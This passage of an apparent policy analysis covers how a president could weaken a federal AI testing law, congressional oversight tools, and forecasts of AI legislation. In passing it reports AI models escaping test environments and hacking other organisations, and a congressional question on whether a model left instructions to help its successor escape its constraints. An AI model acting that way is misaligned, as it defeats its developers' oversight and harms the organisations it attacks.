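The Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed," but a statute on AI testing would leave many decisions to officials who answer to him. The table lists the main ways those officials could weaken the law and what a sponsor could write into the bill to prevent this.

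| Method | Past case | Drafting remedy | Main cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing statement | Pandemic lending, 2020 | Companies report directly to Congress | Secrets may leak |
| Late rules | Broadband guidance, 2026 | Deadlines with an automatic fallback | Congress has to write technical rules |
| Narrow rules | Company ownership reports, 2025 | Limits on exemptions | The law goes out of date sooner |
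| Unspent money | Foreign aid, 2025 | Multi-year money or industry fees | Less control for Congress, or dependence on industry |
| Unfilled posts | Federal Election Commission, 2025 | A named substitute | Less authority at the top |
| Weak enforcement | TikTok, 2025 | Lawsuits by states or individuals | Inconsistent rulings and fewer Republican votes |

### Signing statements

When a president signs a bill, he can issue a statement explaining how he interprets it. The statement doesn't change the law, but he can use it to tell officials which parts he thinks they may disregard.

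In March 2020, Congress created a special inspector general to oversee a $500 billion pandemic lending fund. The law required the inspector general to tell Congress if an agency unreasonably withheld information. Trump signed it but wrote in a signing statement that he wouldn't treat this provision as allowing reports to Congress without presidential supervision. The inspector general later sent Congress regular reports, so the statement may have had little effect.

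Trump could make the same claim about an AI law that required the Commerce Department to pass safety incident reports to Congress. If companies had to send the reports directly to congressional committees, he would have no federal official to supervise. However, more people would see sensitive details, such as how a model got around its safeguards. Congress could limit this by requiring a short summary and keeping the technical report in a secure facility.

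### Late and narrow rules

Many laws take effect only after an agency writes rules, so an agency can delay the law by delaying the rules. For example, states expected guidance by March 11, 2026 on how to spend leftover broadband money, but Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported that the agency in charge had postponed it to review comments. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators it would take about two more months. The guidance still hadn't appeared in late June, according to Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD 'Non Deployment Funds'* (2026). Members of Congress had been asking since August 2025 and had received no reply by mid-May, according to a letter from Rep. McClain Delaney's office (2026).

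A deadline in a bill only slightly limits an agency's ability to delay. Courts can order an agency to issue an overdue rule, but a lawsuit can take a year or more, and judges often give the agency extra time. The Commerce Department also missed the deadline that Trump himself set for its list of state laws.

Congress can strengthen a deadline by specifying what happens if the agency misses it. In 1984 it told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste by certain dates, and banned the burial of untreated waste if the standards were late. This gave industry a reason to want the rules, and the agency issued them largely on time. An AI law could similarly make large developers follow SB 53's requirements nationwide until the Commerce Department finished its own rules. But if a missed deadline blocked new models altogether, officials could stop American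 AI development by doing nothing, and Trump's argument about China would be much stronger.

Duties that bind companies directly are simpler. Suppose Trump signed the FRONTIER Act in July 2027, with rules due at the end of that year and the first safety plans due in July 2028. If the plans had to wait for the rules and the Commerce Department issued them a year late, the plans would slip to July 2029, six months after Trump left office. If the statute specified what a plan must contain, the July 2028 date would hold. But Congress would then have to write technical requirements for a fast-changing technology and pass another law to correct a mistake.

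An agency can also issue a rule on time but make it cover almost nobody. The defense bill that Congress passed over Trump's veto in January 2021 included the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to tell the Treasury Department who really owned them. The act let the Treasury Secretary exempt companies whose reports wouldn't serve the public interest. In March 2025, Trump's Treasury Department exempted every company formed in the United States, which removed more than 99% of the roughly 32 million companies the original rule had covered.

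That case should worry anyone who plans to override a veto of an AI bill. The FRONTIER Act would give an official a similar but more limited power to raise its thresholds. A sponsor could remove that power, or make any increase expire after a year. But a fixed threshold would cover more small companies as computing power gets cheaper, and Republicans who worry about startups could fairly object to that.

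Courts may now be more willing to reject a narrow agency rule, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The change helps challengers less when Congress has clearly given an official the power to make exemptions.

### Money and staff

Testing frontier models takes experts and computing power, so a government testing office with no money could do little testing. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president can ask Congress to cancel spending and withhold the money for 45 days while Congress decides. In late August 2025, Trump asked to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The fiscal year ended on September 30, before the 45 days were up, so the money could expire even if Congress did not act on the request. On September 26, the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while a lawsuit continued.

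Congress could protect an AI testing office from this tactic by giving it money that doesn't expire at the end of the year. But officials could still spend the money slowly, and Congress would lose some of the control it gets from setting the office's budget each year. Congress could instead make developers pay for the tests, as the FRONTIER Act does for outside audits, but the evaluators would then depend on the companies they judge. To limit this, the government could collect a fee from every large developer and assign the evaluators itself. Republicans might call the fee a tax on innovation, though, and an administration could also withhold the money collected unless the law required it to pay it out.

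A president can also weaken an agency by leaving its top jobs empty. The Federal Election Commission needs four of its six members to open an investigation or impose a fine. It fell below four members in spring 2025, after Trump removed one commissioner and others left, and it still lacked a quorum at the end of that year. Campaign finance law remained in force, but the commission could do little to enforce it.

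The FRONTIER Act would depend on a new Under Secretary of Commerce. It would also require the very largest developers to hire a licensed evaluator, which they couldn't do if the government issued no licenses. The bill could name the head of CAISI as a substitute until someone fills the post. It could also accept evaluators certified by California if the Commerce Department hadn't licensed any within six months. A substitute would have less influence than a permanent appointee, and some Republicans would dislike giving California a role in federal law.

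Democrats could cause vacancies too. A political scientist told Bose and Reid that a Democratic Senate would be very reluctant to approve Trump's appointments. The FRONTIER Act avoids that problem because its Under Secretary wouldn't need Senate confirmation, but Democrats would then have no say over who got the job.

### Weak enforcement

Trump's handling of the TikTok law is the clearest case of a president declining to enforce a statute. In April 2024, Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell its American business by January 19, 2025, or lose access to American app stores. The law had strong support from both parties, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously. App stores that broke it could owe $5,000 for each user. On January 20, his first day back in office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He then extended the delay several times,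 until a deal to transfer the business closed about a year later.

Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so no state or private group could step in if the attorney general chose not to. Courts rarely intervene in such cases, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges generally shouldn't review an agency's decision not to enforce.

An AI law could let people outside the federal executive branch enforce it, as the FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general do for some violations. State enforcement is probably the most valuable protection in the bill while Trump is president, because he can't order state officials to drop a case. But courts in different states could read the same duty differently, which would bring back part of the patchwork of rules that industry wants to escape. Congress could reduce this problem by sending all such cases to one federal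 court and making states give the federal government 60 days to act first.

Private lawsuits would add enforcers but would suit AI safety less well. Under *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a person suing in federal court over a company's violation of a law must show that it caused them concrete harm, and a skipped safety test usually harms nobody until something goes wrong. Employees punished for reporting violations could show harm much more easily, because they could point to a lost job or lost pay. A broad right to sue would also worry small developers and probably lose the bill Republican votes, so a right limited to whistleblowers seems better.

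### What the remedies could cost in a negotiation

Each remedy reduces Trump's freedom, and he might be more willing to sign a law he expects he can ignore. On the bargaining model's scale of strictness, he would accept a bill up to 4. He might sign a bill that was a 6 on paper if he thought his officials could carry it out as a 4. If the bill had fixed deadlines, tight limits on exemptions and state enforcement, he would have to treat it as a 6 and would probably veto it.

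Democrats could accept weak enforcement until January 2029 in return for a strong law that the next president could fully enforce. This would be risky because developers would have little to fear for about 18 months, and the next president might also oppose the law. If Democrats can win only a few protections, they should probably seek duties that bind companies directly and a narrow role for state attorneys general first. Developers would then have to prepare from the start, even if the Commerce Department did very little.

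## What Democrats can do without the president's signature

Trump can make AI policy without Congress, but from January Democrats will be able to investigate it. Committee chairs can hold hearings, request documents and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over records. The Senate can also refuse to confirm the president's nominees. Trump can't veto any of this, although he can resist some of it. Democrats can use these powers to uncover facts and put pressure on companies, but they would still need a law to make AI developers submit to independent testing.

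### From a letter to a subpoena

Most inquiries begin with a letter, which the recipient can ignore. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that House Democrats sent the company the questions in August 2026. One question was whether a model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints. The Democrats were in the minority, so they couldn't compel OpenAI to answer.

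A letter from the majority carries more weight than one from the minority because a subpoena can follow. In April, Republican committee chairmen wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese AI models. The House Homeland Security Committee later described "productive discussions" with both companies.

Most House committees let the chair issue a subpoena alone, while many Senate committees require a majority vote or the agreement of the senior minority member. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, expects subpoenas early in the year, once committees have organized and adopted their rules. A subpoena must serve a legislative purpose, but courts interpret that broadly, so a committee considering a testing bill could easily justify asking OpenAI for records of failed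 safety tests.

### What happens if someone refuses

Committees usually respond to a refusal by negotiating, and often settle for part of what they asked for. If talks fail, committees have four ways to enforce a subpoena.

| Method | Who must agree | Problem with a company | Problem with an official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal contempt | The chamber, then the Justice Department | Trump's appointees could protect a company he favors | The department declines such cases |
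| Senate lawsuit | 60 senators to end debate, then a judge | Needs four Republicans | The law excludes most officials |
| House lawsuit | A House majority, then a judge | Unsettled law | Can take years |
| Arrest by the chamber | A majority | Neither chamber has done it since 1935 | The same, with a risk of a standoff |

Criminal contempt carries up to a year in jail. Steve Bannon served four months in 2024 for defying a House subpoena, but it was Joe Biden's Justice Department that prosecuted him. The department has long refused to prosecute officials who withhold information because the president has claimed a right to keep it secret. In 2019 the House held Wilbur Ross, then Trump's commerce secretary, in contempt over documents about the census. The department took no action, and the House got the documents only after Trump left office. The current commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, could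 expect the same protection.

A company is in a weaker position to refuse a committee. It can't claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal communications confidential. Its customers and investors may see a refusal as an admission of guilt, and it will want a say when the same committees write AI bills. Trump's Justice Department could decline to prosecute, but prosecutors generally have five years to bring such a case, so a new administration could bring it in 2029 unless Trump had pardoned those responsible.

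The Senate has the best legal tool for enforcing subpoenas against companies. Under a 1978 law, it can ask a federal judge to order compliance without involving the Justice Department. But Republicans could filibuster the resolution authorizing the lawsuit. The House needs only a majority to sue, but it has no equivalent law, and courts haven't settled whether it needs one. The House sued to make Trump's former White House counsel Don McGahn testify, and he testified more than two years after he was first subpoenaed.

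### Refusing nominees

If all 44 Republican senators supported a nominee, Trump would still need six Democrats and Vice President JD Vance's tie-breaking vote. Chuck Schumer could also refuse to schedule a vote.

The Senate's power to reject nominees matters only when a post is vacant, since officials already confirmed can stay. The Commerce Department officials in charge of chip exports and technical standards need confirmation, but the head of its AI testing office, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), doesn't. Trump can fill a vacancy with an acting official, usually for up to 210 days and for longer while a nomination is pending. By rejecting a nominee, Democrats might weaken an office they want to be strong and leave Trump in control of it.

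Democrats may gain more by bargaining over nominations. In 1973, Democratic senators refused to confirm Elliot Richardson as Richard Nixon's attorney general until he agreed to appoint a special prosecutor for the Watergate scandal. Nixon had the prosecutor fired five months later. Democrats should therefore ask for something the administration can do before the confirmation vote, such as publishing its framework for testing frontier models.

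### Inquiries into AI companies

On October 28, 2026, Zoe Lofgren, Frank Pallone of New Jersey and other senior House Democrats on committees that deal with AI wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX. They made House Democrats' most ambitious request to the AI companies, asking them to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, including cases of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Congress needed "the best information available" before it legislated, according to Lofgren's press release, carried by Targeted News Service.

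The 48-hour limit is much stricter than the 15 days in Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's kill switch bill, but the companies can decline the request. A subpoena would only partly solve this, because it generally covers testimony and existing records. A committee could make OpenAI hand over its log of past incidents, but a permanent duty to report new ones would require a law.

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI chief executives to testify under oath. In August, he asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings immediately, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta announced that their models had escaped test environments and hacked other organizations, according to his *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026). Starting in January, Democratic leaders and committee chairs can schedule the hearings themselves.

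Some Democrats have also asked OpenAI to change its policies. In late October, 20 House members asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers and continue the company's model pause until there was independent oversight, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). A committee can question Altman about the pause but can't order him to continue it.

A few inquiries have support from both parties. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, its senior Democrat, jointly requested a briefing on the OpenAI escape (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). Joint inquiries are the most useful to a bill's sponsor because Republicans who helped gather the evidence may be more willing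 to act on it.

### Inquiries into the administration's AI decisions

The largest inquiry Democrats have announced so far concerns chips. On November 23, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, and its board said it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government". *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia, Lutnick and the Commerce Department. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to know which officials gave the input, and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, asked much the same question.

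Congressional committees have already found it easier to schedule company executives than officials. Three House committees still planned to interview Huang on December 1, but Lutnick was no longer on the witness list for a Senate Banking Committee hearing two days later. A Democratic chair could subpoena Lutnick in 2027 but would have trouble enforcing the subpoena.

*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators wrote to the administration in October about industry's influence on its unpublished testing framework. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Hearings could establish which models the framework covers and who helped write it.

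If the Commerce Department still refused, a committee could subpoena OpenAI and Anthropic for any copies they had received. The Justice Department might go to court to stop them from complying. It did so in 1976, after a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for the government's wiretap requests. The judges told Congress and the administration to negotiate.

Democrats could also use spending bills to press for answers. Carlos Uriarte, a partner at the law firm Morrison Foerster, has raised the possibility of making national security funding depend on compliance with oversight requests, according to the firm's *Democrats Prep DOJ Subpoenas, Oversight Tools With Majority Win* (2026).

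Agencies will also have to explain why they didn't act. In *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026), the privacy lawyer Omer Tene predicts that Congress will examine what the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) "chooses not to do" about AI, as well as what it does.

On November 12, Lofgren sent letters telling more than 30 companies, individuals and agencies to preserve their records, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026). The recipients include a rare-earths company and several climate scientists, so the letters weren't only about AI. She warned private recipients that her committee might treat a failure to keep records as deliberate obstruction.

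### What lawyers are telling AI companies

On November 17, the law firm WilmerHale told clients to expect questions about how they test models before release, decide what the models may be used for, and monitor them afterward. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) adds that Congress may ask about companies' donations to the White House ballroom and the Chinese models they host. The firm advises companies to review their past dealings with government before January and check how they keep documents. It sells this kind of advice, so it has a reason to emphasize the risk. But WilmerHale's *After the Election* (2026) reports that Robert Garcia of California, who is set to chair the House Oversight Committee, posted "LAWYER UP" in response to the election results.

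The firm also tells companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that each one is consistent with what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

Suppose a company that signed the White House accord announces, perhaps to avoid regulation, that outside auditors review every frontier model before release. A committee then obtains an email showing that the company skipped a review. The FTC could treat the announcement as a deceptive practice, and a state attorney general could sue under state consumer law. California's SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

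*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency has already subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Morrison Foerster points out that state attorneys general can also use committee reports to guide their own cases. This may be the most practical way for congressional oversight to change a company's behavior without a new law, because a state can seek penalties that a committee can't impose. In November, Democrats won the attorney general's office from Republicans in Texas, Georgia, Iowa and Kansas.

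However, if committees can publish what they receive, companies may promise less and write down less. Engineers might then stop describing near misses frankly in internal reports, which would make accidents harder to prevent. Committees could reduce this risk by keeping technical details confidential and publishing only their main findings.

### Whether investigations lead to laws

The law firm WilmerHale thinks committees will use investigations to lay the groundwork for legislation on AI and other subjects. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, considers comprehensive legislation unlikely and expects Congress to turn to hearings instead.

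The record on social media supports the more pessimistic view. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg testified in 2018 about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of users. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, told senators in 2021 what the company's researchers had found about harm to teenagers. At another hearing, in January 2024, Zuckerberg apologized to parents who blamed social media for harm to their children. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 that July, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. After nearly seven years of prominent hearings, the country still had no general federal privacy law.

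Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen recalls in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (Hendrix, 2026) that Congress first became interested in regulating AI after the release of ChatGPT, but lost interest after about six months.

A Senate investigation of Backpage, a classified advertising site that sex traffickers used, led to a law. A subcommittee under Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Claire McCaskill, a Missouri Democrat, began the inquiry in 2015. When Backpage defied a subpoena, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to enforce it in court, and won. The documents it obtained showed that the company had deleted words such as "teenage" from advertisements before publishing them, which hid signs that the people advertised were children. Section 230 had protected Backpage from victims' lawsuits. Portman introduced a bill to remove that protection in sex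 trafficking cases, and Trump signed a version of it in April 2018.

The Backpage inquiry had several advantages. It focused on one harm, found specific misconduct and identified the legal protection that Congress needed to remove. Both parties led it, and large technology companies dropped their opposition after Congress changed the bill. The social media hearings, by contrast, covered privacy, elections, addiction and child safety, and members disagreed about the remedies.

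For AI, the closest equivalent would be evidence that a company had concealed a serious safety incident. It would support an incident-reporting law much more directly than testimony about AI's general dangers would. It would do less to support letting the government pause models, because members could agree that the company had behaved badly and still not trust the government with that power.

Even a successful investigation might take too long. Trump signed the Backpage law about 30 months after the subpoena that the Senate enforced. On the same timetable, a subpoena in February 2027 would lead to a law in August 2029, seven months after he leaves office. The process would be much shorter if the company cooperated. The Backpage law also achieved less than its supporters hoped. By March 2021, federal prosecutors had brought only one case under its new criminal provision.

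### Investigating a president whose signature Democrats need

Investigations could make Trump less willing to sign an AI bill. In May 2019 he walked out of a meeting on infrastructure with Schumer and Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, and said he wouldn't work with Democrats until they ended their investigations of him. They never reached an infrastructure deal. But he was still willing to sign a bill he wanted. In January 2020, a month after the House impeached him, he signed the law implementing his trade agreement with Mexico and Canada.

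Sponsors of a testing bill could reduce the risk by keeping hearings on AI safety separate from inquiries into Trump's conduct. The Commerce and Science committees could examine the companies, preferably with Republican partners, while Garcia's committee investigates alleged corruption. But WilmerHale warns that chairs may compete for the same subjects. Jamie Raskin of Maryland, who is in line to chair the House Judiciary Committee, has been meeting with House Democratic leaders to divide the work, according to Morrison Foerster.

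## How to judge the forecasts

Published forecasts about AI legislation in 2027 range from "steep odds" to a strong bill within months. They conflict less than they seem to, because some are about whether a bill will pass Congress and others are about whether one will become law.

### Passing Congress and becoming law

The chance of a law depends on several separate estimates:

Chance of a law = chance that Congress passes a bill × (chance that Trump accepts it + chance that he vetoes it × chance of an override)

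Suppose one analyst expects Democrats to pass a strong bill whatever Trump says. She gives the bill a 60% chance of passing Congress, a 30% chance of Trump accepting it if it passes, and a 5% chance of an override if he vetoes it. Her estimate of the chance that it becomes law is 0.60 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05), or about 20%.

Her colleague expects Senate Republicans to block anything Trump hasn't approved in advance. He gives a bill only a 25% chance of passing Congress but, if it passes, an 80% chance of Trump accepting it. Like her, he gives a veto override a 5% chance, so his estimate for a law is 0.25 × (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.05), also about 20%. They agree about the chance of a law, even though she thinks Congress will probably pass an AI bill and he thinks it probably won't.

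Forecasters also mean different things by "AI legislation". A budget increase for the Commerce Department's testing office, a ban on companion chatbots for children, and a testing requirement for frontier models would all count, but their chances of passing differ greatly.

### What each forecaster predicts

Reuters reported on November 6, in an article carried by Claims Journal, that any AI legislation would face "steep odds" while Trump is in office, because he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. This forecast is about bills becoming law. Reuters also reported that Trump offered that day to work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI.

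The same report quotes Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the investment firm Raymond James: "The probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate." Mills thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, and that Democrats could put AI rules into bills Congress must pass every year. He gives no number, so he may still think a law is unlikely. For example, he could call the probability "much higher" if most people expected a 5% chance and he expected 15%.

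On November 16, NPR's McQue expected Democrats to face stiff opposition from the administration. That opposition is close to certain, but a bill could still become law because a president can oppose it for months and then sign a weaker version.

Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, made the boldest forecast. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), published the morning after the election, he suspected that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027. He expected it to set strict safety standards, require tests and official approval for the strongest models, and displace fewer state laws. He was less sure about the president, writing that events "could lead Trump to sign" such a bill but that nothing about Trump is certain.

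Other outlooks are harder to prove wrong. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), a Lawfare article, argues that the midterms could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state rules. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026), a Fox Business report, cites analysts who expect capital spending on AI to remain robust in 2027, which could happen with or without a new law.

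The safest prediction is that Congress will investigate more, which Franzen, Bracy and the law firm WilmerHale all expect. Investigations don't need Trump's signature.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Event | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | AI legislation faces steep odds | January 2029 | Becoming law | None obvious |
| Ed Mills | Legislation is likelier than people think | None | Unclear | Sells research to investors |
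| Hashim | A bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act passes | First few months of 2027 | Passing Congress | Edits a newsletter on AI policy |
| Hashim | Trump could sign it | None | Becoming law | The same |
| McQue | The administration opposes regulation | None | Neither | None obvious |
| Smith | A federal standard is possible | None | Becoming law | None obvious |
| WilmerHale | More oversight and enforcement | 2027 | Neither | Sells advice on investigations |

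Forecasters' interests can affect which possibilities they emphasize, though that doesn't make their forecasts wrong. Investors pay for research that differs from what they believe, so Mills has some reason to stress an overlooked risk. A newsletter on AI policy attracts more readers when Congress seems about to act. Trahan, who argues that Democrats can't wait until 2028, needs colleagues to believe that her bill can pass. Londono expects the veto to favor light-touch rules, which his institute also prefers.

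### Testing Hashim's forecast

Hashim gave a rough deadline and described the bill's contents, so readers will be able to check whether he was right. His assumptions about the election were close to the result. He wrote that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives, and they have 56 and 260.

He argues that the Republicans' defeat will make them more willing to defy Trump, so Democrats should find it easier to win over the four Republican senators they need. He also thinks members of Congress will fear the AI industry's money less. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and executives, entered only one competitive race, in South Carolina, and lost it. Funds that support AI safety won many races.

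These are good reasons to expect a bill to pass eventually, but the timing looks too optimistic. The Take It Down Act, which almost nobody opposed, took from January to late April 2025 to get through both chambers, even though the Senate had already passed a version in the previous Congress. A contested bill on frontier models would probably take longer, and Hakeem Jeffries plans to spend the first 100 days on other subjects. The House could plausibly pass a bill by the summer, but both chambers passing one before May would be remarkably quick.

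Hashim's reasons for thinking Trump might sign are weaker. He suggests that Trump hates losing and might remove the advisers who led him to defeat. But David Sacks attacked Dario Amodei's proposals at the end of November, while still advising Trump. Hashim also expects AI companies to soften their opposition because they don't want to upset Congress or a possible Democratic president in 2029. Amodei's support for legislation fits that prediction, though the White House has treated such support as a reason for suspicion.

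The two parts of the forecast are also in tension. Trump would find a stronger bill harder to sign, and a bill that reached him early in 2027 would arrive when he has said he will be vetoing bills. Hashim could be right that Congress will pass a bill, and Trump could still veto it. A weaker bill that took longer to pass might have a better chance of becoming law.

### Forecasts from earlier in 2026

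The deadlines for some forecasts have already passed or are near. In March, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios was confident that the parties could agree on an AI framework before the next Congress, though he acknowledged "a big challenge", according to *Tech* (2026), an article on Ted Lieu's website. The current Congress has less than a month left and has not passed one.

Another hopeful sign came on September 10. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cited a Semafor report that Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on an AI safety bill. Thune led the Senate and Cruz chaired its Commerce Committee, so few senators were better placed to get a bill to a vote, but this one hasn't become law either.

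The pessimistic forecasts were more accurate. In May, NPR's Shivaram (2026) saw no indication that Congress would regulate AI anytime soon. McDaniel (2026), also of NPR, reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate by mid-September, but progress still looked slow. On September 28, News From The States judged that neither Congress nor Trump was likely to act.

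Predicting that Congress won't do something is usually safe, so this record doesn't prove much skill. It also comes from a Republican Congress whose leaders had little interest in scheduling AI bills. Democratic control will remove that obstacle in January, but Trump will still have his veto, so the record is a poor guide to whether a bill will pass and a somewhat better one to whether it will become law. Forecasts made before the election, such as those in Brookings' *The midterm effect* (October 2026), were too early to account for the Democrats' 56-seat Senate majority.

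### What polls can show about a veto

Polls this autumn found strong support for AI rules. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), but the White House opposes a new regulator. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported for AP-NORC that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

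The October Reuters/Ipsos poll is one of the better ones for judging Republican opinion because a news agency sponsored it and the published results include a party breakdown. It ran for six days and ended on October 5. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that 57% of registered voters thought the administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress. A third of Republicans criticized the administration, according to 商傳媒's Chinese-language summary, *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

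Republican support varies with the question. The table adds results from two polls. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a survey by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. *Trump and AI* (2026) is an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16. It deserves less weight because its results sheet lists no pollster or sponsor.

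| Position | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put safety ahead of innovation | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% |
| Want stricter government regulation | Reuters/Ipsos | 80% | 61% |
| Want more regulation | Navigator Research | 74% | 61% |
| Support limits on building data centers | Reuters/Ipsos | 69% | 43% |
| Approve of Trump's AI policy | *Trump and AI* | 4% | 40% |

Most Republicans probably do support regulation. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in August included 324 Republicans, with a margin of error of 5.6 points for that group (Ipsos 2026). If October's sample was similar, the 61% found then would have a range of about 55% to 67%. Two polls with different sponsors also produced the same figure.

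But Republican voters can want safety rules without blaming Trump for their absence. In *Trump and AI*, 73% of Republicans wanted safety first and only 18% disapproved of Trump's AI policy, so at least 55% wanted safety first without disapproving of his policy. Among Republicans, 42% weren't sure what they thought of the policy, and 28% believed he put safety ahead of innovation. A Republican senator who voted to override a veto would have to explain to these voters why the president was wrong.

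Trump could also change what Republican voters think. *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), by Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope, found that Republicans who were told Trump supported a policy became more likely to support it, whether it was liberal or conservative. If he denounced a testing bill, some of the 61% would probably turn against it. Republican voters would be unlikely to punish him for signing one.

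Even very broad public support doesn't guarantee votes in Congress. In 2013, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but an amendment to expand the checks got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Opponents cared more about the issue and were more willing to choose candidates based on it. AI legislation may face the same problem, since Navigator's respondents wanted Congress to pay more attention to AI but ranked it below inflation and the economy.

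State polls are more relevant to an override than national ones. More than 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio backed AI safety measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*). Republicans Chuck Grassley of Iowa and Bernie Moreno of Ohio will still be in the Senate in 2027. The best evidence would be a poll asking Republicans in those states whether their senator should vote to override Trump's veto of a specific AI bill.

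Polls may be more useful for predicting Trump's own decision. In November, 56% of registered voters disapproved of his handling of AI and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He can't run again, but he may want to help his party in 2028, and signing a popular bill would hurt him less politically than losing an override vote. These incentives make a deal more attractive to him, but they don't show that he wants one.

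### What the fall in technology shares can show

The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on Thursday, November 5, two days after the election, and closed about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Smith estimates that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value over the days after the vote and suggests that investors were reacting to the new Congress.

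Reuters attributed the fall to fears that the new Congress would slow AI development and that companies' huge spending on AI won't earn enough. The index was already about 7% below its record before Thursday's fall. Investors also knew by Wednesday morning that Democrats had won both chambers, so if that was the main cause, it is odd that the sharpest fall came a day later. They may, however, have needed time to study the local results.

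Those local results could lower share prices without any federal law. Besides the ballot measures against data centers, Hashim expects new Democratic governors in Georgia and Texas to limit construction. Goldman Sachs warned investors on November 4 that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the country's planned growth in data center capacity. Trump can't veto a county's ballot measure or a governor's decision, so shares could fall steeply even if every investor expected him to veto every AI bill.

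A price also combines how likely an event is with how much it would cost. Suppose a federal AI law would reduce the value of Nasdaq companies by 20%. If the election made that law 10 percentage points likelier, shares should fall by 2%. The election would have to make the law 27.5 points likelier to explain the whole 5.5% fall. A smaller change in the odds would be enough if investors expected a harsher law, and we can't tell from the price alone how harsh a law they expected.

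Share prices could be more useful on the day the White House formally threatens to veto an AI bill. If AI shares rose within minutes and the rest of the market didn't, investors had probably thought the bill could become law. If AI shares barely moved, investors had either expected the veto or thought the bill would cost AI companies little.

### Signs to watch in 2027

A sign that a law will pass is useful only if it is more likely in a year that produces a law than in a year that doesn't. House passage of a strong bill is a weak sign, because Democrats have the votes either way. A reader might start with a 20% chance of a law, or odds of 1 to 4. If a group of Republican senators sponsors the bill, and such sponsorship is twice as likely in a year that produces a law, the odds rise to 2 to 4, or a chance of about 33%.

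A serious accident could happen at any time, and Mills's forecast depends partly on one. It should raise the estimate if Americans are visibly harmed and Republicans respond by sponsoring bills. The estimate should fall again if Trump issues an order that satisfies them. The other signs have at least approximate dates:

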